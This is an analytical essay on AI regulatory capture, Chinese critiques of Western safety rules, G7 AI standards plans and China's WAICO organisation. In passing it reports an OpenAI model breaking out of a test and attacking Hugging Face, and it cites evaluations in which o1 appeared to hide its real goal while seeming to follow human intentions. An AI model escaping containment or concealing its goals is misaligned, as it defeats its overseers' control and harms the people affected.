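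Much the same dispute continued in 2026, when David Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, replies that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. This answers the fear that rules would kill the industry but not Gans's argument, because the industry in his example thrives while large firms absorb small ones.

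### Asking for protection from a Chinese rival

In March 2025, OpenAI made a different kind of request in response to the Trump administration's call for comments on its plan for AI. OpenAI described DeepSeek as "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available" and warned that the Chinese government could make the company hand over users' data or manipulate its models to cause harm. According to the Internet Governance Project, an American research group, OpenAI called for a ban on Chinese-produced models in all the countries that the Biden administration's export rules had placed in the most trusted tier.

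The Internet Governance Project called this neo-mercantilism, a strategy that combines trade protection with the pursuit of state power. It denied that the Chinese state subsidised DeepSeek or controlled how people used it. It also accused OpenAI of confusing DeepSeek's app with its model. The app runs on servers in China, so the concern about user data has some basis there. But anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers without sending data to DeepSeek. A ban on the model would exclude a competitor without removing much of the privacy risk, although the worry about manipulation would remain.

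In the filing, OpenAI also opposed the hundreds of AI laws and bills in American states, arguing that they would slow American companies in their race with China. It was asking for fewer rules for itself and a ban on its competitor. This is much closer to Stigler's tariff than the 2023 licensing proposal was, because a licence would have applied to OpenAI too.

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 reopened the argument. More than 50 technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter against broad restrictions on open-weight models, and OpenAI later supported it. Anthropic did not sign. Li Daili (2026) reports in *Anthropic 否认支持禁止开源权重 AI，呼吁加强安全测试* that the company denied wanting a ban, and that Amodei instead asked for tighter controls on chip exports to China, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory testing of all sufficiently capable models,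 open or closed.

Only the first of these mentions China, although the distillation complaint was aimed largely at Chinese companies. The third would also apply to Anthropic. In *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat*, Provos (2026) argues that compulsory testing of this kind would bind law-abiding American companies but wouldn't stop open-weight models from spreading. If that is right, it would do little to protect American companies from Chinese ones, whatever its effect on smaller American firms.

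### What Chinese writers took from the West

Chinese readers have had easy access to this dispute. Bit Wise (2024) reports in *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* that several Chinese outlets quickly translate and analyse interviews with figures such as Altman. But the suspicion that companies favour rules that suit them is obvious enough that Chinese writers could have reached it without the Americans, so borrowing is certain only where a writer names a Western critic.

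In *奉劝Anthropic：闭海无边，开源是岸*, the commentator She Zongming (2026) urges Anthropic to accept open source. The essay cites Sacks, Ng, Elon Musk and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley, who said that Anthropic was defending its own commercial interests. It also cites a Chinese executive, Kai-Fu Lee of the AI company 01.AI, who remarked that it was more interesting to see who had not signed the open letter, and attached a picture of Claude to his remark. She Zongming calls Anthropic Silicon Valley's *jianguan bushou* (监管捕手), roughly a "catcher of regulators", a phrase close to *jianguan fuhuo* (监管俘获), the standard Chinese term for regulatory capture.

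According to the essay, Anthropic's value depends on the scarcity of closed models, so free Chinese models threaten it directly. She Zongming compares the company to a safe maker that tells everyone the streets are full of thieves and lobbies officials to seal any door without one of its products. The essay also describes commercial motives on the other side, saying that Nvidia supports open models because they sell chips, and Microsoft because they bring customers to its cloud.

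*Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a *Global Times* article carried under that title by People's Daily Online, quotes the American investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who said that Amodei's case would concentrate power in Anthropic. It also quotes *The Atlantic* on sceptics who see a "cynical ploy by incumbents". But the three Chinese experts the newspaper interviewed give their own reasons and name no Western critic. One of them, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, says that Amodei wants to restrict Chinese companies' access to American models to protect Anthropic's competitive advantage. Xiao has also argued for Chinese-American cooperation on AI safety.

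Another critic, Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on embodied AI at a Shenzhen institute and once worked with Amodei, explains how talk of danger could benefit AI companies. If people believe that AI will decide the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure", which gives it more political weight, raises barriers to entry in its industry and increases its valuation. Liu thinks the "China threat" serves both American geopolitical competition and the share prices of frontier companies. He still says people should take long-term risks seriously.

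*America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), an unsigned article from Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, comes closest to a full theory of regulatory capture. It cites the American researcher Nathan Lambert on what distillation is, and Musk, who mocked Anthropic for complaining of theft when it had itself trained on pirated books. The article says that companies worried about their "competitive moat" want the government to protect them, and that the government also has its own reasons for turning a technical question into a political one. It says the losers are Chinese models and, more broadly, countries of the Global South that must live with "unilaterally defined 'security red lines'".

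Its main example of a double standard is weaker than it looks. The American company behind the coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and at first did not say so, but Moonshot had published K2.5 for others to use. Anthropic accused Chinese laboratories of using fraudulent accounts to extract the abilities of a model it had not published.

Li Yang's commentary in China Daily, *Closed-model protection call due to anxiety of competition* (2026), makes a better argument, which She Zongming also uses. After an OpenAI model broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, investigators asked leading closed models for help. The models' safeguards blocked the work, and the investigators finished it with GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu. This is evidence on whether open models help defenders, a question of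 safety rather than motives. But it is only one incident, and Amodei objects that nobody can recall an open model once criminals have it.

The two changes that Chinese writers made to the Western charge of regulatory capture are therefore not equally well supported. Many of these writers say that China is the competitor being excluded, and the 2025 filing gives them good grounds. Fewer say that companies have captured the American state. Liu and the Fudan article describe something closer to an alliance, in which the government and the industry each want something from the other.

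### Similar reasoning without the borrowing

The journalist Chen Yuli makes the most detailed capture argument in Huxiu's *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (2026), an article on a draft bill that Anthropic had privately given to members of Congress. It draws on American news reports but does not rely on American critics of capture, and it focuses throughout on firms and latecomers.

Under the draft, the government could halt a frontier model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger from biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. That danger would have to be one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in losses. The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal judge. Chen Yuli points out that no publicly known AI accident would have met these conditions, and that other agencies could no longer stop a model on their own.

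The framework on which Anthropic based the draft covers only companies that pass 10^25 FLOP and also have large AI revenues or research budgets. Chen Yuli counts five such companies, all American, and argues that Anthropic's existing procedures fit the proposed rules best, though its compliance costs may not be the lowest because Google is richer. The article calls this advantage *huayuquan* (discourse power) over AI safety, so the term here describes a company's position relative to its American competitors. Like Peltzman, Chen Yuli concludes that the same rules can both protect the public and strengthen the leading companies.

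Chen Yuli worries that regulated companies supply the definitions, the tests and the framework for enforcing them. In *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, the AI Now Institute makes a related complaint from the American left, that industry set or helped set many of the safety standards at the British and American institutes.

Other Chinese writers connect the firms to the state more loosely. *AI越狱、硅谷慌了，人类到底在害怕什么？* (2026), published on Huxiu by the Jingzhe Research Institute, mentions speculation that OpenAI and Anthropic want rules to suppress open models. It then describes AI governance as a struggle for global discourse power in which the United States ties its technology to its standards. Presenting these claims together does not show that the firms' aims drive US strategy, or the reverse.

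Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, argued at a Beijing panel in March 2024 that a company's market position decides whether it publishes its models: the best company will not, but the third or fourth might. The idea came from Harry Shum, a former Microsoft executive, and concerned business strategy rather than regulation. Later events fit it fairly well. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) notes that OpenAI released an open model in August 2025 partly because it was less capable than the company's closed ones. The same reasoning applies to Chinese companies. Open models have so far suited both China's AI industry and Beijing, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026).

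The evidence for a Chinese school of capture theory is thin. Most of these examples come from 2026, and most are journalism, commentary or interviews. In *Discussion on open-source and closed-source technology models in era of artificial intelligence*, published in the Chinese Academy of Sciences' journal, Zheng and Li (2025) cite Meta's Yann LeCun in favour of open models and warn that closed ones can lead to monopoly, but they don't accuse anyone of using safety rules to gain a monopoly.

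Some Chinese writers reject the accusation. *讽刺：Anthropic求监管，第一个被监管“反噬”*, an article about Anthropic's troubles from the finance outlet TMTPost, notes that competitors, former employees and independent scientists have all given similar warnings about AI. It argues that "marketing" cannot explain why so many people with different interests agree.

### Has anyone captured the American state?

Several leading companies have opposed the main safety rules, which they would be expected to support and gain from if they had captured their regulators. OpenAI and Meta opposed California's SB 1047. Meta also refused to sign the EU's code of practice in July 2025, saying it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code.

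Meta's refusal to sign the code counts against the claim that safety rules suit big companies, since Meta could easily afford lawyers and testers. The refusal is compatible with Chen Yuli's narrower claim that rules suit the companies whose practices they resemble, because Meta had built its strategy on open models and the code's signatories mostly sold closed ones. But the narrower claim is about a contest between American companies and gives no reason to expect Chinese companies to lose.

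The American government has also acted against a company that asked it for rules. On 10 June 2026 Amodei called for compulsory testing of frontier models and for government power to block them. Two days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to withdraw both for a time. Dong Jing reports in *“Fable5下架”引发AI监管“武器化”猜测* that officials cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models, after Amazon described a flaw in the models' safeguards. A former State Department lawyer called the legal reasoning quite a leap.

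Suhail (2026), a critic posting on X, called it naive to think that Anthropic's plan had backfired. In Suhail's view, Anthropic wanted the government to step in because rivals would then have to follow rules that Anthropic already followed. Like Zhu and Su's account of Washington and the Global Partnership on AI, this reading would fit any outcome.

A more careful critic could say that an unwelcome rule may still protect a company later. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both received government approval before the wide release of their latest models, so they now have experience that a newcomer lacks. Anthropic's draft bill would also turn this improvised control into a fixed procedure. Chen Yuli traces that proposal to the company's treatment earlier in 2026, when the government banned its products from federal agencies and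 labelled it a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Anthropic won in court in August. If Anthropic had captured its regulator, it would hardly need a law to protect itself from that regulator.

The June order hurt an American company, but its purpose was to keep foreigners away from American models. It is therefore evidence against capture, but also evidence for the broader Chinese claim that Washington uses security rules to hold on to its lead. The same is true of chip controls, which the government has imposed at Nvidia's expense. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an interview with Cai Cuihong, explains that Nvidia fears losing revenue and influence over standards if Chinese companies cannot buy its chips, while Anthropic supports the controls.

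The two arguments are harder to combine than many commentators assume. Capture requires a government that serves companies against the public interest, while the discourse-power argument requires one that pursues its own aims even when its companies object. Cai describes government and Silicon Valley as dependent on each other and often in conflict, with government departments that want different things. This account fits the record of 2026 better than either a captured state or a single American plan.

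American companies do not all share an interest in excluding Chinese models. According to Li Yang, nearly 200 American start-ups told the White House that losing access to Chinese open models would cripple hundreds of businesses. These start-ups resemble Stigler's consumers, who pay for the tariff. OpenAI's position is less clear. It backed the open letter but, according to a *New York Times* report cited by She Zongming, also joined Anthropic in privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese models.

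Cai nevertheless warns that Washington could exclude Chinese models without announcing a ban, by making American companies liable for using them or leaving them out of government purchases. *Musk v. OpenAI* (2026), also from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, suggests that safety audits could become a reason for export controls and raise costs for poorer countries. Both are forecasts that can be checked against future American policy.

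Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes testing every model for cyber risks, biological risks and loss of human control, and making access to the American market depend on the results. This offers a way to distinguish safety concerns from protectionism. If Kimi K3 passed the tests that Claude had to pass, and Anthropic or OpenAI still asked the government to keep it out, they would need a reason other than the dangers those tests measure.

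## Western statements of intent to write the rules

American government documents since 2021 have openly stated that the United States intends to lead in writing the world's AI rules, and European leaders have expressed similar hopes for Europe. Chinese analysts who see safety norms as instruments of power can therefore quote these statements rather than infer Western motives.

Western statements about writing the rules could support the claim that Western governments want to lead rule-making, that they want to keep China out of it, or that their concern about safety is a pretext. Each claim needs different evidence. A statement's authority also depends on who made it, whether in Washington, Paris or Beijing.

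### The American documents

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018 as an advisory body, with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt as its chair. Its final report, published in March 2021, was not binding. In NSCAI's *Chair and Vice Chair Letter*, Schmidt and Robert Work wrote that "the AI competition is also a values competition". They wanted democracies to build privacy protection into technical standards.

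NSCAI's *A Favorable International Technology Order*, a chapter summary, divides the "authoritarian challenge" into five parts, the first of which is competition with Western technology firms for market share. The commissioners proposed an Emerging Technology Coalition of allies and partners that would develop standards and norms "in support of democratic values", coordinate export controls and offer alternatives to "digital infrastructure made in China". A footnote quotes a researcher's warning that Chinese digital investment could eventually close some developing countries to American forces. The commissioners put values, sales and military access in one plan, so a Chinese reader can see that the norms had a strategic purpose.

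The same commissioners wanted regular high-level talks with China on emerging technology, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*. They refused to support a global ban on autonomous weapons that use AI, writing that a ban was "not currently in the interest of U.S. or international security" and that China and Russia would ignore it. They preferred to develop standards for such weapons, which is close to the American position that Zhu and Su described at the UN weapons talks a year later.

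The Executive Office of the President's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) carries more weight because it is a directive that President Biden gave to his own government that October. Biden told officials to "take an active role in steering global AI norms and institutions" and gave the State Department 120 days to write a strategy for promoting "internationally shared definitions, norms, expectations, and standards, consistent with United States policy". He was asking diplomats to get other countries to adopt American definitions without forcing them to, which is very nearly what Chinese scholars mean by discourse power.

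Biden did, however, leave room for norms that countries other than allies could accept. The strategy had to build on texts including the G7's code of conduct, the OECD's principles and a UN General Assembly resolution of March 2024 that the United States had drafted and China had co-sponsored. It also had to include "guidance on engaging with competitors". By the time the 120 days ran out on 21 February 2025, President Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110, one of the main American texts that the new norms were supposed to match.

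The Trump administration kept Biden's ambition to lead but changed the approach. Biden had relied mainly on diplomacy to spread American norms, whereas Trump's officials expected standards to follow from market share. In the introduction to their *AI Action Plan* of July 2025, they wrote that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain economic and "military" benefits (reproduced in *Noteworthy* (2025), an annotated edition from the Washington think tank CNAS). The plan's government web page has almost the same sentence, with "security" in place of "military". Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the plan would help ensure that America "sets the technological gold standard worldwide" (quoted in ABS-CBN's *Trump admin unveils AI strategy to maintain US dominance*). This reliance on market share is closer than Biden's approach to Zhao Kejin's account of discourse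 power, in which rules alone are not enough.

The US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* has a section headed "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies", the line that a Chinese critic could quote most easily. The section is less focused on China than its heading suggests. The six bodies it names include the G7 and the OECD, to which China does not belong. Officials complained that too many international efforts had promoted burdensome regulation, that some had produced vague codes of conduct with "cultural agendas" at odds with American values, and that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Only the last complaint is about China. The G7 had issued a code of conduct, and Biden's memorandum had treated it as a model nine months before the plan. The plan tells the State and Commerce departments to argue "vigorously"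 for the American approach in these bodies, but it doesn't propose removing China from any of them.

The Action Plan is much blunter about technology. It proposes denying advanced computing to "foreign adversaries" and considering secondary tariffs against allies that sell what American companies cannot. It also proposes agreeing controls among smaller groups of countries rather than depending only on treaty bodies.

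In the plan, officials also told the national standards agency, NIST, to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. Dong Ting could cite this as proof that governments define AI risk to suit themselves, although the officials' rivals in this case were other Americans.

An analyst in the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* found that the US AI Action Plan treated partners largely as customers or obstacles, yet called its aim of countering China in governance bodies "a good and welcome inclusion". Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) notes that Chinese open models may appeal to countries worried about their sovereignty. The wish to limit Chinese influence therefore extends beyond the US government, but other Western analysts doubt that this plan will win over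 many countries.

### European leaders

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, its executive vice-president Margrethe Vestager said the EU was "spearheading the development of new global norms". This stated an intent to lead as clearly as anything from Washington. Vestager tied the norms to trust in AI and to European competitiveness, and didn't present them as a way of countering China.

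Chinese researchers have noticed European ambitions too. In *Research Trends of Artificial Intelligence Governance by Think Tanks in the West* (2026), Lang and Zhang call an August 2025 talk in Washington by Lucilla Sioli, the director of the EU's AI Office, an "important signal" that the EU wanted to join the AI race and become one of the leaders in the field. That ambition covers industry as well as rules, and it fits the EU's fear of falling behind better than it fits a plan to hold China back.

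A sharper European statement came from President Emmanuel Macron of France in June 2026, after the G7 summit at Évian.

### The Évian summit and a US-led standards body

On the summit's last day, the leaders had lunch with about a dozen technology executives. At the closed meeting, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to shape international AI rules, according to *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026). The account comes from two people who spoke anonymously to CNBC. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for an international testing forum. The lunch produced no binding commitments.

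Macron then told reporters that better regulation must prevent frontier models from "falling into the hands of authoritarian regimes" (*Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron*, 2026, official English excerpts). The governments planned for a group of democracies to build a platform to "jointly establish common standards", and for ministers to meet in September to complete the work. Macron didn't name China in this passage, but nearly all listeners would have understood that a group of democracies excluded it.

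The leaders' written text is far milder. The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) has one paragraph on AI, in which the leaders ask finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss its opportunities and risks, and ask cyber experts to share information. They mention no rival. None of the nine statements the leaders adopted at Évian was mainly about AI governance. Macron's remarks are the host's account of a plan and have less authority than a text all seven governments approved.

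Macron's account suggests that leaving China out was a choice. Six days before the lunch, the G7 and its partners had held a videoconference with China on imbalances in the world economy, and Macron said China would be included as that work continued. The same governments planned to set standards for frontier AI without it. Democracies may reasonably want to discuss attacks by hostile states in private. But Chinese developers are close to the frontier, so standards they had no part in writing and no reason to follow would leave much of the danger unaddressed.

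techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reports that the leaders also discussed giving "trusted partners" outside the United States access to advanced American models. Bitter's *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (2026) concludes that the resulting framework "excludes China altogether", which leaves the framework's claim to universal legitimacy in doubt. Beijing responded on the day of the lunch, and The Next Web's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026) quotes a senior economic official, Zhao Haibing, criticising "closed, exclusive and monopolistic approaches to tech development". The same article notes that the United States and China had nevertheless said in May that they would work together on AI guardrails.

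The other G7 members did not simply accept American leadership either. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic that month had cut off allies along with everyone else. *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) quotes Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, saying that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI". Canada had just announced a plan to help middle powers develop an alternative to the biggest AI companies, although Constantin reports that it also welcomed the proposed US-led coalition. Canada was not following a common Western plan, since it backed American leadership and prepared for its failure in the same month.

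Hassabis had told the leaders that they needed "a U.S.-led standards body" working closely with "the international democratic community". Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) calls the companies' proposal "obviously self-serving" but recommends accepting it, provided that governments and civil society take part and the standards are enforceable. The paper discloses that Google is a Brookings donor. One of its models is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989 to write standards against money laundering. Countries that failed to comply risked being blacklisted and cut off from financial markets.

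That precedent partly supports the Chinese complaint, because a club of rich countries wrote rules that outsiders had to follow. China joined in 2007, 18 years after the club was founded, so it had no say in the original standards. But the club did admit China, which weakens the complaint, and the founders of an AI standards body could choose to do the same.

Hassabis gave more detail in July. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) describes his proposal that laboratories share each new frontier model with a self-regulatory organisation 30 days before launch. If the organisation found major risks, it could coordinate a slowdown in development.

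Whoever ran this body would decide in practice what counts as a major risk, which is the advantage Chinese analysts warn about. A Chinese laboratory that joined would have to show its model to an American-led organisation a month before releasing it. If it refused to join, foreign customers might treat its models as untested. However, a slowdown would apply first to the members, including Google, and give outsiders time to catch up, so someone who wanted only to preserve the American lead would have little reason to propose it.

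### A Tsinghua preview of the safety institutes' network

Chinese institutes had been following such plans for years. Tsinghua's CISS publishes a regular bulletin on foreign research into AI and international security, and its eleventh issue covered the international network of AI safety institutes. *人工智能安全研究所国际网络会议前瞻* (Gao Longxu, 2024) previewed the network's first meeting, held in San Francisco that November.

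Gao expected common principles and shared test data to reduce duplicated work and lower compliance costs for companies that operate in several countries. Gao also took the risks seriously, citing evaluations in which OpenAI's o1 model appeared to follow human intentions while hiding its real goal.

Gao also gave two warnings in the preview. The first was that the meeting would speed up the division of AI governance into blocs. If Western countries shared laboratories, tests and standards, they could form an exclusive network with a "core circle" of members and an "outer circle" of countries facing stricter checks. The second was that a system that graded models by risk would make the members look like responsible regulators while giving developers elsewhere more procedures to complete. This is the argument about unequal compliance costs, applied to an institution that had not yet acted.

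Gao also warned of "involution" (*neijuan*, 内卷), a popular Chinese term for competition that uses up effort without producing progress. Governments would hold rival summits and issue symbolic declarations to gain discourse power, but few would enforce anything. Here Gao accuses governments of showing off rather than seeking control, and the criticism applies to any country that hosts a summit, not only Western ones.

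The forecast of a Western bloc was only partly right, since the network's members included Singapore and Kenya. Gao had also thought that participants might discuss agreements with some binding force, but they settled for a joint statement on how to assess risks. Macron's platform of democracies resembles Gao's "core circle" more than the network does.

All 19 works in Gao's bibliography are in English, and nine come from three American think tanks: Brookings, the Carnegie Endowment and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Much of what a Chinese specialist such as Gao learns about American intentions therefore comes from American analysts, who may be more interested in strategy than the officials they write about are.

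### Counting 911 publications

Lang Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Zhang Mengxi, a doctoral student at its university, studied that literature systematically. They searched the websites of seven think tanks for work on AI published between January 2023 and April 2026, including commentaries, interviews and meeting records as well as reports. They screened the results by hand, then read the remaining 911 items and sorted them into five themes.

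| Theme | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Social impact and domestic regulation | 269 | 29.5% |
| National strategy and great-power competition | 247 | 27.1% |
| Military applications and security risks | 179 | 19.6% |
| Industrial development and markets | 122 | 13.4% |
| International cooperation and global governance | 94 | 10.3% |

Rivalry between great powers received more than two and a half times as much attention as international cooperation. The sample can't support the conclusion that this measures Western priorities, though a Chinese reader could take it that way.

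Six of the seven think tanks are American. The seventh, Bruegel in Brussels, contributed 28 items, or 3% of the total, although the sample also includes some work from the European offices of the RAND Corporation and Carnegie. Lang and Zhang selected the institutions partly using a 2020 ranking, published two years before ChatGPT. They left out British institutes such as Chatham House and newer AI safety organisations. The "West" in their title therefore mostly means the Washington area, plus Stanford and RAND.

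The choice of institutions also affects the shares. CSIS and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) largely study security, and about 64% of their items fall under strategy or military affairs, compared with about 37% for the other five think tanks. By Lang and Zhang's percentages, CSIS and CSET produced about half of all the items on those themes. Replacing them with two institutes that study consumer protection would have changed the picture of the West.

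Sorting each item under a single theme is also a problem because some items fit more than one. In April 2026 Kyle Chan of Brookings told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the United States was in intense competition with China but should consider common AI safety protocols with it. Testimony like this belongs under both competition and cooperation. Lang and Zhang don't report testing whether a second reader would sort the items the same way. They also have no separate theme for catastrophic risk, which they discuss under global governance, so the 10.3% doesn't measure how much these think tanks care about safety.

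Readers can't infer an author's position from the theme either. Under the theme of great-power competition, the article describes a long dispute over export controls, in which some CSIS authors want stronger enforcement and others say such measures "are not a grand strategy". Under the theme of cooperation, it cites Carnegie researchers who called BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation "rival coalitions" and wanted Western countries to develop standards with democracies such as India. It also cites a paper by Yoshua Bengio and others on which areas of technical safety research rival states could share.

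RAND researchers tracked AI projects that the Chinese government had helped finance in developing countries, and warned that these exports could increase China's influence over technical standards and governance rules. Yao and colleagues make the same argument about great powers and their ecosystems, but accuse a different country. Analysts on both sides treat standards as a source of power, though only the Chinese analysts have a common name for it, "discourse power".

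Lang and Zhang draw a moderate conclusion. They expect tighter controls on chips and frontier models, competition for markets in the Global South, and limited room for talks on catastrophic risks. They advise China to view the rivalry "rationally and objectively" and to make its rules more compatible with those of other countries. They do not argue that Western safety work is a cover for other aims.

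### Leadership, exclusion and pretext

The documents clearly show that Western governments want to lead in setting AI rules. Biden and Trump disagreed about whether the world needed more AI rules or fewer, but both wanted Americans to write them. Most powerful states want rules that suit them, though, and wanting to write the rules doesn't show that any particular rule is bad or that other countries will adopt it.

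The documents support the charge that these governments want to exclude China from advanced technology and from standard-setting among democracies, but not from AI governance as a whole. The governments say openly that they want to keep advanced chips and the most capable models from certain rivals, and they plan to write some standards among democracies. In the UN and the worldwide standards bodies, where China already has a seat, American officials propose to outargue it. In direct talks, they treat it as a partner in managing risk.

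A club that writes rules for its own members does not obviously wrong China, just as the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation does not obviously wrong France. Chinese analysts' complaint becomes serious when the club's rules determine whether outsiders can sell their products or borrow money, as the money-laundering blacklist does. Macron's platform had no such power in June 2026. The analysts would have a much stronger case if its members later required outsiders to comply with the rules before entering their markets.

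The claim that safety is a pretext has the least support. People use a pretext to hide what they want, but these officials put their rivalry with China in headings. In the passage on international bodies, Trump's officials objected that those bodies regulated too much and didn't appeal to safety. When they discussed dangerous capabilities, they started with American models. The Action Plan calls the risks in those models a likely "preview" of what adversaries will soon possess, and gives this as a reason to test them. This argument is self-interested, but it makes sense only if the risks are real.

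Both administrations also wanted measures that would bring the United States no obvious advantage over China. Biden's memorandum required the Commerce Department to set up tests of frontier models for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for the ability to act autonomously. Trump's officials wanted to require every institution with federal research funding to buy synthetic genetic material only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. This would take up American scientists' time and money, and it would protect people in other countries as well.

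None of this proves that safety is the only motive. The model tests were voluntary, so they placed little burden on companies. Biden's memorandum has a classified annex on countering adversaries, which outsiders cannot check. A danger could still be real even if officials had exaggerated it for strategic reasons. Better evidence of a pretext would be internal records in which officials dismissed a risk they warned about in public, or restrictions that didn't match the risk they were supposed to reduce.

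The "trusted partners" scheme could provide evidence of the second kind. If Washington grants access to countries that can keep a model secure from thieves and hostile governments, its choices will fit the stated concern. If it admits a careless ally and refuses a careful neutral country, or asks countries to buy American chips in return, the Chinese suspicion will be much harder to dismiss.

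## China's own effort to shape AI norms

Chinese leaders also want to shape global AI rules. Since 2023 they have put forward an initiative, an action plan and a treaty for a new organisation. All three call for every state to have a say in the rules, in keeping with the aims of the United Nations. Yet the new organisation is outside the UN, and China proposed it, will host it and was the first country to ratify its treaty.

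### From an initiative to an organisation

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. In it, China called for more representation and a greater voice for developing countries, opposed exclusive groups that hold other countries back, and supported discussions within the UN on creating an international institution to govern AI. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* identifies two of the Initiative's principles as the groundwork for what followed: respect for national sovereignty in the use of AI, and AI as a global public good under the UN.

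These two principles can conflict, because a global public good needs some common rules, while sovereignty lets each government refuse the rules it dislikes. They are compatible only if governments write the rules jointly and each then decides how to apply them at home.

Premier Li Qiang presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai in July 2025. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment article, describes a 13-point road map that covers AI safety, computing infrastructure, data standards and sustainable development. The plan calls the UN the "main channel" for building a fair system of governance and refers to the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024. At the same event, Li proposed a new global AI organisation but gave few details. A government white paper of June 2026 repeated the proposal and called for UN-led AI governance, according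 to TRT World's *China calls for global AI body, greater Global South representation*.

China had already had one clear success at the UN in July 2024, when the General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution on building AI capacity. China and Zambia now chair a group of about 80 countries and UN bodies that promotes this work. Governments also put capacity-building first in their submissions before the Geneva dialogue in 2026. China may have set that agenda, or it may have chosen a subject that poor countries already cared about. The second explanation is at least as likely, since governments without computing power would probably have noticed the lack without a Chinese resolution.

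### The founding agreement

Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement on the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 16 July 2026. The title of Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) overstates how global the organization is, since no member of the G7 or the EU signed. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records eight more signatories at the end of the month. The total was 38 by mid-August, according to Stanciuc's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026).

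SESEC lists the first 37 members. Sixteen are in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. They include Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Vietnam. India, which belongs to BRICS and hosted the 2026 AI summit, is not on the list, and neither are Nigeria and Mexico. A Chinese science exchange centre estimates that these members cover nearly half of the world's territory and population, but their share of population is closer to 40%, and more than two-fifths of those people live in China.

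Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, goes through the agreement article by article. WAICO may deal only with civilian AI. Its functions are to:

- match members that need AI with suppliers;
- improve cooperation on capacity-building;
- coordinate development strategies, governance rules and technical standards;
- encourage joint research and open-source development;
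- promote global governance that converges with the UN's work;
- cooperate with other international organisations.

None of these functions involves inspecting laboratories, licensing models or punishing a member. Magliveras nevertheless thinks WAICO could produce legally binding principles without a new treaty, which would be a large step for a coordinating body. Three days after the signing, Xinhua's report on the organisation's priorities, *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), called WAICO a platform for exchange and cooperation that would put no "unnecessary" constraints on members' AI development. That wording would allow constraints that members consider necessary, but they would have to agree on them first.

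A Council of all members makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. Sytnik (2026), in *Интеллектуальное большинство*, a commentary by a member of Russia's BRICS expert council, notes that each member has one vote. The Council needs two-thirds of the members present and must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. The arithmetic works out as follows when nobody abstains:

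| Members | Needed for a quorum | Votes to pass at a bare quorum | Votes to pass if all attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

Magliveras gives lower figures, 13 votes in a body of 29 and a single vote in a body of three, but these are correct only if one of the members present abstains. China formally has no more power than a smaller member such as Lesotho. In a full Council of 38, it would need 25 other votes to pass a proposal over objections and 12 others to block one.

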